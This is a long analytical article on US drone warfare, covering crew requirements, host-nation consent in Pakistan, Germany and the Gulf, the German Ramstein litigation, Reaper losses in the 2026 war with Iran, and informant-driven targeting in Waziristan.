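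Analysts received about 8,900 reports of mobile phone data a month in Afghanistan, but only 160 in Somalia and 50 in Yemen. The team attributed this shortage to weak airborne sensors and limited eavesdropping from the ground. To make up for the lack of access on the ground, it recommended more airborne equipment for intercepting mobile phones and, in the longer term, more collection from computer networks. It also recommended more captures by local forces working with small teams of American advisers. Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency until 2014, told The Intercept that relying so heavily on intercepts was risky in itself, because a phone call can be a deception and the phone may not be with its owner.

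### What one orbit needs on the ground

An orbit also depends on a great many people, most of them far from the target. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) breaks down the workforce for 24 hours of coverage with four aircraft:

| Where they work | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forward base | 55 maintainers, 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators | 63 |
| Mission control | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 8 maintainers, 16 leaders | 54 |
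| Analysis centres | 30 video analysts, 12 signals intelligence staff, 16 weapons and tactics staff, 14 maintainers, 23 leaders | 95 |

This makes 212 people. Gregory counts 192, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170. The totals depend on whom one counts, but The Guardian and Gregory both put about 30% of the workforce near the fighting. The Guardian's breakdown omits guards, cooks, firefighters and air traffic controllers, so the actual number of people at a forward base must be higher unless the host country or another unit supplies them.

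One pilot's seat has to be filled for 168 hours a week. Shared equally among ten pilots, that is about 17 hours each, which leaves time for briefings, training and leave. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, the head of the Air Force's training command complained that one drone took ten people to fly. The Institute for Defense Analyses suggested treating launch, transit, surveillance and the use of weapons as separate jobs, so that government civilians could do some of them.

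A more distant base increases some of this work and leaves the rest unchanged. In the illustrative example, one orbit takes 29 flying hours a day at 500 km and 72 at 2,000 km. Pilots and mechanics would have about two and a half times as much flying to support, and the base's fuel needs would rise by roughly the same factor. Analysts would still have 24 hours of video to watch a day.

The forward base needs a runway, parking space, fuel tanks, workshops and somewhere safe to keep missiles. Unless crews control takeoff and landing by satellite, it also needs a cockpit and antennas for the landing crew. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes how this crew switches on the drone's satellite terminal before handing over control.

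Just getting the drones to a base takes time. Ground crews have to reassemble and test them after a cargo plane delivers them, Major General David Nahom said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CENTCOM First, MQ-9 Reapers Fly to New Assignment*. When crews in the Middle East flew Reapers directly to a new base instead, the move took less than a tenth of the time.

Adding aircraft can also overwhelm an airfield. During the period of the Pentagon study, the number of Predators in Djibouti rose from three to six. They shared Camp Lemonnier with the U-28s, whose constant flights added to air traffic control problems. In 2013, after a series of crashes, the military moved the drones to another airstrip in the country. The Pentagon team also considered bases closer to the targets, which would have saved flying time on every mission, but it described building them as a "slow and politically challenging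 process".

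## Permission from host governments

A drone campaign may need permission from other governments to use an airfield closer to its target, relay signals through their territory, fly over it, and kill people inside it. On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike killed five people in Khashamer, a village in Yemen. Drones over Yemen usually took off from Djibouti and received their commands through Ramstein, in Germany. A strike like this one therefore needed permission from Djibouti to use the runway, from Germany to relay the signals, and from Yemen to fly over the country and fire the missile.

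Some of these permissions are easier to hide than others. A base is hard to keep secret for long because aircraft, fuel and foreigners keep arriving. A relay station is easier to hide because it needs little more than a fenced plot and a cable. A government can allow an overflight and then deny it, since nothing is left on the ground. If a government secretly agrees to a strike, however, it has to explain the deaths. It can claim the strike as its own or protest against the ally it gave permission to, and Pakistan did both.

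### Pakistan's secret bargain

The first known CIA drone strike in Pakistan killed Nek Muhammad, a tribal leader the Pakistani government wanted dead. He had led a rebellion in South Waziristan, on the Afghan border. In June 2004, a week after Islamabad ordered his capture or killing, a Predator fired a missile at the house where he was staying, according to Airwars. Five other people reportedly died, including two boys aged 10 and 16. Salon's *The secret kill deal that began CIA's Pakistan drone war* (2013) points out that the Pakistani military lied when it claimed the strike as its own.

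In April 2013, nine years after Nek Muhammad was killed, Mark Mazzetti reported that the CIA had agreed to kill Muhammad in return for access to Pakistani airspace, according to the summary in *Mark Mazzetti New York Times Article on U.S.-Pakistani Cooperation over Drone Strikes* (Rozenshtein, 2013). Pakistan's main spy agency, the ISI, would let Predators hunt al-Qaeda there, according to an account of Mazzetti's reporting by RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan in 2004, acknowledged the deal the same month Mazzetti's article appeared.

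Pakistan's leaders stayed involved long after that first strike. In October 2013 the Washington Post obtained top-secret CIA documents and Pakistani diplomatic memos and concluded from them that top Pakistani officials had endorsed the strikes for years and routinely received classified briefings on them, including casualty counts, according to WRVO (2013). The Express Tribune's *Pakistan secretly endorsed drone strikes* (2013) reported that one memo described a location the Americans had hit at the Pakistani government's request. The story broke while Nawaz Sharif, by then prime minister, was at the White House urging an end to the attacks, which most Pakistanis disliked.

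Secrecy also made it hard to tell what the permission covered. Mazzetti's sources described permission to hunt al-Qaeda, but RFE/RL cites American intelligence reports that the Obama administration killed hundreds of suspected lower-level militants in the tribal areas. Pakistan's leaders may well have accepted this, since they were getting the briefings, but nobody outside the arrangement could check whether they had.

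### Leaving Shamsi

Pakistan also lent the United States the Shamsi airfield in its remote south-west. After American commandos killed bin Laden in a Pakistani garrison town in May 2011 without telling the Pakistani government beforehand, parliament passed a resolution protesting the raid. The following month the defence minister said, "We have told them to leave the Shamsi airbase," and added that the Americans had already begun moving equipment out (Common Dreams, 2011). The Express Tribune (2011) reported that December that American officials had said their people would stay and the flights would continue. The Americans remained at Shamsi for another five months after the minister's announcement.

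Pakistan gave its second, more serious order to leave Shamsi after a NATO air attack killed 24 Pakistani soldiers near the Afghan border on 26 November 2011. Within a day or so, the cabinet's defence committee, citing parliament's resolution from May, told the Americans to leave the base and closed NATO's supply routes into Afghanistan, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Pakistan Orders Closure of key US Airbase* (2011). The Americans had 15 days to leave. Masood (2011) reported that the defence minister also said Pakistan would allow no more drone attacks. On 11 December the last flight left with American staff and equipment, and the Pakistani military moved in, according to the military's account in VOA's *Pakistan* (2011).

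The eviction seems to have made little difference to the campaign. The drones' main bases were already in Afghanistan, and they used Shamsi when bad weather kept them from returning there, according to WBUR (2011). The American ambassador, Cameron Munter, also described Shamsi as a backup for bad weather or mechanical trouble and predicted no significant cut in strikes, according to DW's *Pakistan air base* (2011). Munter had reason to play down the loss, but an American government source told The Express Tribune that the United States had spent months building up other launch sites in case Pakistan expelled it. Nearly two years later, Sharif was still asking Obama to stop the strikes.

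Pakistan could take back a runway because its soldiers could occupy it, but the strikes did not end when it announced that it would allow no more.

### Whether secret consent counts

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another. A state does not break this rule by joining an internal conflict at the invitation of the government there. Talmon explains that Germany's Higher Administrative Court in Münster found in 2019 that American drone strikes in Yemen had the Yemeni government's consent and so did not breach Article 2(4). The Federal Administrative Court agreed the following year.

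Without consent, the United States would have needed another justification, most obviously self-defence. The Münster judges were unconvinced by that argument because they could not identify any imminent attack on the United States by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch or the local Islamic State, and they held that a general threat of terrorism was not enough. The legal case for using force in Yemen therefore rested mainly on consent, even though the government that gave it had lost large parts of the country to the Houthi rebels. Consent only settles whether a foreign state may use force there, but the laws of war still protect civilians whatever their government has agreed to.

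A government's consent can be valid without being public. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the standard rules on state responsibility in 2001, said that consent must be clearly established and actually expressed rather than presumed, and that it covers only acts within its limits. According to the leaked files, Pakistan's leaders went beyond silence by taking briefings and, at least once, asking for a strike.

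Ben Emmerson, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, visited Pakistan and reported in 2013 that its government had not tacitly consented to the drones. Salon compared this with Mazzetti's account of a deal with at least the Pakistani military. The two accounts can be reconciled because Pakistan's government had changed. In 2004 the army ran the country, so a promise from its leader was nearly equivalent to a promise from the state. By the end of 2011, a civilian cabinet had publicly refused consent, backed by a parliamentary resolution.

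The strikes in the Post's documents also date from 2011 or earlier. The evidence of consent is thus fairly strong until about the time of the eviction and thin after it. Secret consent probably counts while the people who gave it can speak for the state, but it's hard to see how it could remain valid after the cabinet publicly refused. Any later secret agreement that overrode this refusal would need separate evidence.

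### The Yemeni case against Germany

In December 2011, the month Pakistan took back Shamsi, Germany's defence ministry told the American forces that it had no objections to a new satellite relay station at Ramstein. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) reports that the Americans had informed the ministry of the plan in April 2010 and November 2011, and had said that the station would help control armed drones abroad. American forces were already using the base under treaties on the stationing of foreign troops.

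Germany's permission had a limit. According to *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025), Berlin said it had repeatedly obtained assurances that drone missions would not be "launched, controlled or commanded from Germany". Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supported the plaintiffs, objected that all data going to and from the drones passes through Ramstein. Both statements can be true, because a relay transmits orders given elsewhere. The Americans had relied on much the same distinction in 2001, when they were arming the Predator and moved its crews out of Germany but left the uplink there.

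The dead at Khashamer included a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. In October 2014 relatives of the cleric sued the German government in Cologne to make it stop the use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen. They relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Over the next eleven years four courts ruled on the case.

| Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
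| Cologne Administrative Court | 27 May 2015 | Dismissed the case because the government's view of the law was reasonable |
| Higher Administrative Court, Münster | 19 March 2019 | Told the government to make sure the strikes complied with international law |
| Federal Administrative Court | 25 November 2020 | Overturned the Münster ruling because it had not established a pattern of violations |
| Federal Constitutional Court | 15 July 2025 | Rejected the plaintiffs' complaint |

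The Münster ruling was the closest the plaintiffs came to winning. The judges had considerable doubts about whether the United States was properly separating fighters from civilians, because it treated its fight with al-Qaeda and associated groups as a single war that could extend worldwide. They noted reports of attacks on members of al-Qaeda's religious and propaganda wings. Even so, they considered drone strikes in Yemen's civil war lawful in principle. They ruled that Germany did not have to close the relay and that the plaintiffs could "merely demand" that Germany assure itself of the strikes' legality, as translated in the ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*.

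### The Constitutional Court's test

Two of the plaintiffs took the case to the Constitutional Court in 2021. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025) reproduces the main passages of the judgment. The court started from Germany's general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core of the laws of war, even in matters that reach abroad. A person can sue only if this mandate has become a concrete duty to protect that person. The duty can extend to foreigners living in other countries, because nothing in the Basic Law limits it to Germans or residents.

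Germany's top court set two conditions for Germany's general mandate to protect human rights to become a specific duty when another state carries out the killing. As reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), there must be a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law.

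The court said that a sufficient connection requires "a specific contribution by German state organs of a certain weight". Judges must weigh all the circumstances. The decision to strike does not have to have been made in Germany, since allowing another state to endanger lives can be enough. Ramstein seemed to qualify because the relay station served these missions in particular, the government knew about it, and it was on territory where Germany could act (paragraph 118).

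The plaintiffs failed to establish a sufficient danger of systematic violations. They needed weighty evidence that such violations were "not merely possible" but seriously to be feared (paragraph 103), though they did not have to show that the United States had already broken the law systematically. The central dispute was over whom an army may target. The United States considers anyone who belongs to an armed group, formally or by function, a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view and in principle requires a person to take a direct part in hostilities.

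The court did not choose between them. It held that the American position was legally tenable (paragraph 133), and so was the German government's assessment of it as such (paragraph 132). Under the official headnotes, which Frau and Brunner print, judges must give great weight to the government's legal view as long as a reasonable case exists for it. This deference made the case very hard to win, because the plaintiffs had to show more than that Washington was probably wrong about the law. They had to show that its position was indefensible, or that its practice strayed well outside that position.

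Because the court found that Germany had no duty, it did not decide whether Germany's talks with Washington and the American assurances would have fulfilled one (paragraph 159). The Federal Administrative Court had thought they would.

After the Ramstein ruling, the two plaintiffs, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, asked, "Where else can we turn for justice?" (ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025)). Schüller was more hopeful and said the ruling left room for future cases. Such cases would still be hard to win, because the ruling's new test does little about a problem Talmon raised in 2021: plaintiffs could hardly prove a pattern of illegal strikes when the United States held the evidence. In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court also dismissed a complaint by a Palestinian in Gaza against German arms exports to Israel (ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses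 constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026)). Frau and Brunner found that the judges relied heavily on the Ramstein reasoning.

The relay permission therefore remains a political decision. Berlin can withdraw it or attach conditions, but for now German courts won't force it to. In return, allowing the relay helps Germany remain a useful ally, which is a less tangible benefit than the killing of a rebel. The Constitutional Court treated both that usefulness and the country's ability to act in foreign policy as protected by the constitution.

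### Saudi and Emirati limits in 2026

In January 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they would not let anyone use their territory to attack Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February anyway. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, and its strikes on Gulf countries damaged infrastructure and drove away visitors. By May, forecasters expected hotel occupancy in Dubai to be 10% in the second quarter, down from 80% before the war. A country that hosts foreign bases can suffer economic damage from a war it tried to stay out of.

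President Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to guide ships through the strait, on Sunday 3 May and paused it that Tuesday. Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access to airspace* (2026) cites an NBC News report in which two American officials said that Saudi Arabia had, between the announcement and the pause, suspended American access to Prince Sultan Air Base and Saudi airspace. Another official told Drop Site News that Kuwait had done the same. Protecting shipping from the air depends on the same runways and airspace as a drone campaign, although the suspensions were not about Reapers in particular.

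Accounts conflict on how much access the Saudis refused. NBC's sources described a suspension of access. Two Saudi sources told AFP that the ban covered only flights for this operation and that the Americans could still use the bases and airspace for other purposes (AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026)). The Saudi version is more detailed, and it fits a government that wanted to stop one plan without losing its main protector. All of these sources were anonymous, though, and the Saudis had reason to play down the dispute.

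The accounts also conflict on why the operation stopped. Trump said he was pausing it to reach a deal with Iran. Middle East Eye's headline credits the Gulf states with derailing it, although the article mostly establishes that their refusals came before the pause. AFP mentions a flare-up with Iran that had strained the ceasefire. Any of these could have contributed. The refusals probably mattered a lot, because protecting ships in the Gulf would have been considerably harder without Saudi and Kuwaiti airspace, and a president has little reason to admit that an ally refused a request.

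### Reapers for Ecuador and Colombia

That autumn the United States found hosts that welcomed the aircraft. *What Will Growing MQ-9 Presence Mean for SOUTHCOM?* (South, 2026) collects press reports that the Pentagon supplied several Reapers to Ecuador and Colombia and moved others from Africa Command to Southern Command, which covers Latin America. Officials in both countries confirmed to local media that they were receiving Reapers. The two commands declined to comment on any movement, so the number that left Africa is unknown.

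The aircraft are meant for the fight against drug cartels, and they clearly benefit the host. Southern Command told South that unmanned systems help partner countries watch their own territory and decide when to intercept traffickers. Experts thought the surge could also give the United States more options for strikes. A host that has accepted surveillance aircraft would still have to give separate permission for those.

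The move shows that drones can be sent to another continent within weeks when they are no longer welcome somewhere or no longer a priority there. It doesn't mean that the United States had given up on drones in Africa. That same October, General Atomics opened its site in North Dakota for flying leased Reapers over the continent.

### Can a host stop a campaign?

Shamsi and the South American deployments suggest that a great power can usually find another host, but in Project Freedom the host seems to have had nearly a veto. Considering the four permissions separately resolves much of this disagreement, because they differ in whether another country can grant them and in what a host can do to enforce a refusal.

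| Permission | Can another country supply it? | What can the host do if the attacker ignores a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Often, if one is close enough | Occupy the airfield |
| Relay | Yes, with time to build a station | Shut the site |
| Overflight | Sometimes, by a longer route | Shoot at the aircraft |
| Strike | No | Shoot at the aircraft, or withdraw other help |

Permission to use a base is the easiest kind for a host government to withdraw and often the easiest to replace, depending on geography. When Pakistan expelled the Americans from Shamsi in 2011, the United States still had plenty of runways in Afghanistan, next to Pakistan's tribal areas. After it lost those runways in 2021, the nearest alternative was the Gulf, which required long flights around Iran. Losing Shamsi at that point would have been much more damaging.

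Only Pakistan can consent to strikes in Pakistan, so there is no legal way around its refusal. In practice, though, a government that won't fire on the aircraft can do little except protest and withdraw other help, as Pakistan did when it closed the supply routes.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how much notice the host gives. The Americans had months to prepare for losing Shamsi but only a couple of days to deal with the Saudi refusal. A host has the most power when it refuses after an operation has started, but if it does this too often, the foreign force will start looking for another host. A host can also end the whole arrangement, as Niger did when it expelled American forces in 2024.

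Germany may have had more leverage than any other host government, though it settled for assurances. Until the backup relay station in Italy was ready, a German refusal could have disrupted drone flights over several countries at once.

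## Defended airspace and attacks on bases

In the earlier campaigns, governments that wanted drones out of their airspace mostly protested rather than shooting at them. The Houthi rebels in Yemen and the Iranian military have shot at them, and by August 2026 the American military had lost about a quarter of its Reapers in the war with Iran.

### Why a Reaper is easy to hit

A Reaper's top speed is about 300 miles per hour, while a fighter jet can reach 1,200 to 1,900, according to *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*, a March 2026 CBS News report carried by WDEF. The Reaper was designed for counter-terrorism against enemies with little air defence. Before the war with Iran, the Air Force was considering phasing it out because it was too slow and too visible to survive against a country like China.

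The Reaper's great advantage is that it can stay over an area for hours, but this also increases its risk of being shot down. Suppose missiles have a 1% chance of bringing down an aircraft for each hour it spends within their range. Its chance of surviving $T$ hours is then $0.99^T$. A jet that crosses the area in six minutes has about a 0.1% chance of being shot down, while a Reaper that circles for ten hours has a nearly 10% chance. The real gap is probably wider, because a slow aircraft is also easier to hit.

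Radar-guided missile systems send out radio pulses that an aircraft can detect. Infrared systems track the aircraft by its heat without giving themselves away, so their missiles can arrive with little warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* cites current and former officials who said infrared systems were particularly effective against Reapers over Yemen in 2025. Two F-16 pilots won medals that year for dodging Houthi missiles. A Reaper pilot has little chance of doing the same, because the aircraft is much slower and the pilot sees everything up to a second late.

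### Losses over Yemen

Counts of the Reapers lost to the Houthis vary. The same article gives more than a dozen since late 2023, including at least half a dozen in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports 17 over nine years, while *Bloomberg*, as relayed by Antiwar.com, reports that the Houthis shot down about 20 in 2024 and 2025 alone. The last two figures can't both be right. Even the lowest count is high for a rebel movement, though the Houthis had Iranian backing.

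### At least 45 Reapers lost to the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CBS News counted 11 lost Reapers by 9 March, the tenth day of the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* put the number at nearly 30 by 20 May. A congressional tally published that week was slightly lower, with 25 drones of all types among 42 aircraft lost or damaged (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*).

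On 13 August three American officials told the Washington Post that the military had lost at least 45 Reaper drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* carries the Post's report, which puts the prewar fleet at about 185, with 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps. Other published totals are higher, and this one excludes the intelligence agencies' drones. The Marines said they had lost none, so the Air Force must have lost about 27% of its Reapers.

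In June, The Washington Times also used the figure of 45, but for all Reapers lost in the Middle East since 2017, combining 28 from the war with Iran and 17 from Yemen.

Iranian missiles shot down only some of the 45 drones. A fourth official told the Post that an unspecified number crashed after their control links failed, so the automatic routine for a lost link evidently did not save them. Iranian strikes destroyed others on the ground.

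The August figure is probably out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), titled after the American name for the campaign, still listed 45 Reapers in October, but that number came from an article published on 13 August. On 7 November, Linnemann (2026), in *MQ-9*, reported that Iran was claiming its 56th. Eleven days later, Iran's army said it had shot down another east of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Press TV's *Iran shoots down another US MQ-9 Reaper drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, and Iran has a strong incentive to exaggerate its count. Still, 56 is not far out of line with the American figure, which was a minimum and by then about three months old.

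The early losses allow a very rough estimate of the risk. When the fighting was heaviest, crews kept about twelve orbits going over Iran at once, people familiar with the operations told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Twelve orbits flown continuously for ten days would total 2,880 hours over the country. With 11 losses, that is one Reaper about every 260 hours, or every eleven days for a single continuous orbit. The true rate in the air could be higher if crews flew fewer orbits on most days, or lower if some of the 11 were destroyed on the ground. The military has declined to publish a detailed breakdown of its flights.

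### Whether the Reaper was worth the losses

General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff and a career fighter pilot, told Congress on 20 May that the MQ-9 Reaper was perhaps the war's "most valuable player". He said that "no other platform is even close to the MQ-9" in the number of strikes, but declined to give that number.

The large totals in news coverage of the testimony are for the whole American force, which hit more than 13,000 targets in six weeks of heavy fighting. Over 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets, which appeared during the fighting and needed an immediate strike, such as a missile launcher on the move. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the 4,000 figure without specifying which aircraft hit them. The Reapers' share could be large, but nobody has published it. A Hellfire fired at a truck also counts the same in a strike total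 as a heavy bomb dropped on a bunker.

The best public evidence of what the drones did comes from video. *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, examined more than 35 clips released by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. It found that drones had helped destroy at least three radars, several older missile systems and what were probably two launchers for the Khordad-15, one of Iran's more modern air defence missiles. Often the drone's crew marked the target with a laser and another aircraft dropped the bomb. The clips are good evidence that Reapers could hunt the weapons that threatened them, but they can't show how often the drones failed, because Central Command chose which clips to release.

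The researchers also point out that the drones could work deep inside Iran because the United States had local control of the air, which crewed fighters and bombers had helped create. Some Reapers reportedly carried 250-pound glide bombs, which have a longer range than Hellfires, probably so that the aircraft could stay farther from Iranian defences.

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank, reached the opposite conclusion from Wilsbach. She told The Washington Times that the Reaper had proved "completely non-survivable" in the Middle East and that the money would be better spent on satellites and cheap, expendable drones. C. Mark Brinkley, a spokesman for the manufacturer, which still has Reapers to sell, said that predictions that the Reaper would be ineffective in defended airspace "were simply wrong".

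Kavanagh and Wilsbach are partly answering different questions, since an aircraft can be useful and still have a poor chance of returning. Judging whether the Reaper is unusually vulnerable also requires knowing how long each type of aircraft spent within range of Iranian missiles. Cantwell, the retired Reaper commander, called this "an important unknown" and said that any aircraft is very vulnerable while it loiters in search of mobile launchers. Crewed jets may have survived better largely because Reapers did the loitering for them.

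The strongest evidence for Wilsbach's side is the search American forces had to mount after Iran shot down a crewed F-15E in early April, since a downed drone has no crew to rescue or be taken prisoner. The Americans deliberately destroyed two special operations transport planes that were supporting the search, and a helicopter came back damaged. Reapers also took part, firing at men of military age who came within three kilometres of one of the airmen and whom the Americans believed to be a threat.

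Losing aircraft instead of crews makes sense as long as the Air Force can replace the aircraft, and at the moment it mostly can't. General Atomics closed the production line for the MQ-9A, the version the Air Force flies, in 2025. In May the company had fewer than ten to offer, besides retired ones it could refurbish. The military lost about eight a month between February and August. In April, FPRI judged that the exchange of drones for Iranian missile systems still favoured the United States, but the known losses then were at most 11.

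The price of each lost aircraft is also in dispute. The Post puts it at $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons, but the Air Force paid about $16 million apiece under its last contract. For 45 aircraft, the total is roughly $0.7 billion at the contract price and $1.4 billion or more at the Post's. The successor model, the MQ-9B, costs about $30 million, so replacing the fleet would be expensive even if the lower estimate of its value is right.

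The Air Force now wants to buy back as many Reapers as it can while it looks for a successor, but its 2027 budget request puts most of its aircraft money into crewed fighters (Air Force Times, 2026).

### Iranian strikes on the bases

Iran could reach the airfields but not the pilots in the United States. Within 48 hours of the first American strikes, it had hit bases in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) in MEED, a Middle Eastern business magazine. The article described the bases as "targets first and shields only second".

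Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia suffered repeated attacks. One killed an American soldier in early March, and another damaged five KC-135 refueling tankers. On 27 March Iran fired six ballistic missiles and 29 drones at the base, according to Madhani, Magdy and Finley (2026). That attack wounded at least 15 Americans, five of them seriously, NPR (2026) reported. It also hit an E-3 Sentry, a scarce radar aircraft that directs other planes. The Congressional Research Service lists the E-3 as damaged, but pictures in Rogoway (2026), *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike*, suggest it was beyond repair.

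Missiles have hit Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in eastern Jordan, although it is more than 800 km from Iran, on the far side of Iraq. FPRI's researchers learned from interviews that one missile struck a hangar with a Reaper inside. In June, Jordan shot down five missiles heading for the area, with no injuries (Associated Press (2026)). But on 17 July, missiles and drones killed two American service members and left a third missing. Satellites detected fires where the living quarters seemed to be, according to The Aviationist (2026).

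Iran struck the Jordanian base again on the night of 8 September. American forces launched more than 30 Patriot interceptors, but the attack still tore a wing off an A-10 attack plane and lightly damaged about eight F-15Es. The Aviationist (2026) reported that satellite images showed most of the aircraft in the open and the rest under sunshades, which do not protect against flying fragments.

The Congressional Research Service lists 32 crewed U.S. aircraft lost or damaged by October. Iranian strikes hit 15 of them on the ground at the Prince Sultan and Muwaffaq Salti air bases, though most of those needed only repairs.

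By 10 March Iranian strikes had killed seven American soldiers, six at a port in Kuwait and one at Prince Sultan. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still lists seven killed in action as of 30 June, along with 417 wounded, so every American whom Iran killed in the first four months seems to have been on the ground in a host country.

Boulding's model helps explain why forward bases are vulnerable to attack. A forward base sits close to the enemy's home, where the enemy has lost little of its strength to distance. Moving the base back makes it safer, but each orbit then needs more aircraft.

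Central Command responded by spreading its forces out, often to new bases, so that a single attack would destroy less. Each new site needs its own fuel, mechanics and air defences, and possibly another host government's agreement, which is harder to get when hosting is dangerous. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that any country with American bases involved in the attacks should expect a response. The Gulf governments had said that nobody was using their territory for the war, but MEED reported that American tankers flew from bases there in patterns consistent with refuelling bombers. Saudi Arabia limited American flights in May, after more than two months of this.

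### Why earlier drones met so little fire

In Somalia and much of Afghanistan, the people American drones targeted had few weapons that could reach the aircraft. Pakistan had fighter jets that could easily have intercepted a Predator or a Reaper, but it let the strikes continue even after its cabinet had publicly refused to allow them. The CIA's drones survived there because Pakistan's leaders preferred arguing with the United States about the strikes to fighting it.

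Such conditions can change quickly, as they did in Yemen. When Task Force 48-4 hunted al-Qaeda there in 2011 and 2012, the government had agreed to the flights, and the leaked Pentagon study attributed the unit's troubles to distance, too few aircraft and poor intelligence. About a decade later the Reaper was still much the same aircraft, but the Houthis were shooting Reapers down over Yemen.

American planners were avoiding Iranian airspace well before 2026, when they sent Reapers from the Gulf to Afghanistan the long way round.

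## How informants and local partners find targets

Pakistani spies and their informants often told the CIA which houses in Pakistan to watch. An American official said in Reuters' *The drone affair* (2010) that "you need guys on the ground" to say who the targets are, and that the Pakistanis were providing this help. Other officials told Reuters that in many cases the CIA could not have found the militants without it.

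### From a name to a strike

The search usually starts with an informant who knows the target, or knows people who do. According to Just Security's *The Overhyping of Over the Horizon*, the informant often provides a selector, an identifier such as a phone number, email address or social media account that sensors can use to pick out one person. The informant can also say what the target looks like and where he is likely to be at a given time.

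Interception can then turn a phone number into a place, because a receiver on an aircraft can home in on a phone when it transmits. Nek Muhammad, the tribal leader the CIA killed in 2004, was talking on a satellite phone in his compound when he died, according to the political scientist Christine Fair, who draws on a book by Mazzetti. Analysts can sort through intercepts in the United States, but the receiver has to be within range of the phone or attached to the network that carries the call.

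A drone then flies to the location, and its crew compare the people on the screen with the agent's description. The crew can do this, and fire, from another continent. But most men look alike from 20,000 feet, so the crew's confidence depends largely on what people on the ground have told them. An informant near the house may confirm that the target is inside. After the strike, the camera shows rubble and bodies, but the names of the dead have to come from local people or intercepted calls.

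Recruiting the informant is the hardest step to carry out remotely. An officer who can't enter the country can communicate electronically or hire a local go-between, known as a principal agent. According to Just Security, secret communications equipment breaks, and agents who share a go-between may know one another, so one arrest can expose several of them. An officer who never meets a source also finds it harder to tell whether the source is exaggerating, inventing things or working for the other side.

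### Legibility and speed

The political scientist Asfandyar Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness*, argued that such a campaign works when the attacker knows the local population in detail, which he calls legibility, and acts quickly on what it learns, which he calls speed of exploitation.

Legibility means knowing about the whole civilian population as well as the militants hiding in it. Mir said on the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2020) that this knowledge comes before intelligence. Analysts who know who lives in a valley, who phones whom and what an ordinary day looks like are more likely to notice an unusual house. According to Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, the knowledge comes from population records shared by a local partner, mass interception of communications and long observation by drones.

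Speed matters because hunted people keep moving. Suppose a lead's chance of still being right halves every 12 hours. If $L$ leads come in each month and the attacker takes $t$ hours to act, the number still good is

$$U = L \times 0.5^{t/12}$$

With 40 leads a month, an attacker who acts within six hours has about 28 that are still good, while one who takes 36 hours has five. The formula and numbers are illustrative and don't come from Mir, but they show why he needs both halves of the theory. Fast missiles are useless when $L$ is close to zero, and a large network of informants helps little if the attacker arrives two days late. For Mir, acting quickly requires nearby aircraft, staff who can process the reports, and officials below the top level with the authority to approve a strike.

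### Waziristan before and after 2008

Mir's main evidence comes from Waziristan, a mountainous region of Pakistan on the Afghan border. From 2004 to 2007, the United States had little of either capability there. In those years, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, an alliance of militants fighting Pakistan's government, expanded their bases and recruited heavily. From 2008 to 2014, both groups lost bases, and many of their fighters deserted.

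In 2008, the United States sent more drones and surveillance equipment. It also began notifying Pakistan of strikes instead of asking permission, according to Chesney (2011) in *Warrick on the CIA's War*. Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, count nine strikes from 2005 to 2007, 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010.

Pakistan's leaders kept cooperating while protesting the strikes in public. In August 2008 Prime Minister Yusuf Raza Gilani told the American ambassador that he didn't mind the strikes as long as they got the right people. "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it," he said, according to a leaked cable. Crisis Group's *Drones* reports that the CIA had staff at two Pakistani airbases, Shamsi and Shahbaz, and gathered intelligence for strikes from both. By 2010 Pakistani agents were sometimes present at American bases and increasingly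 helped to select targets.

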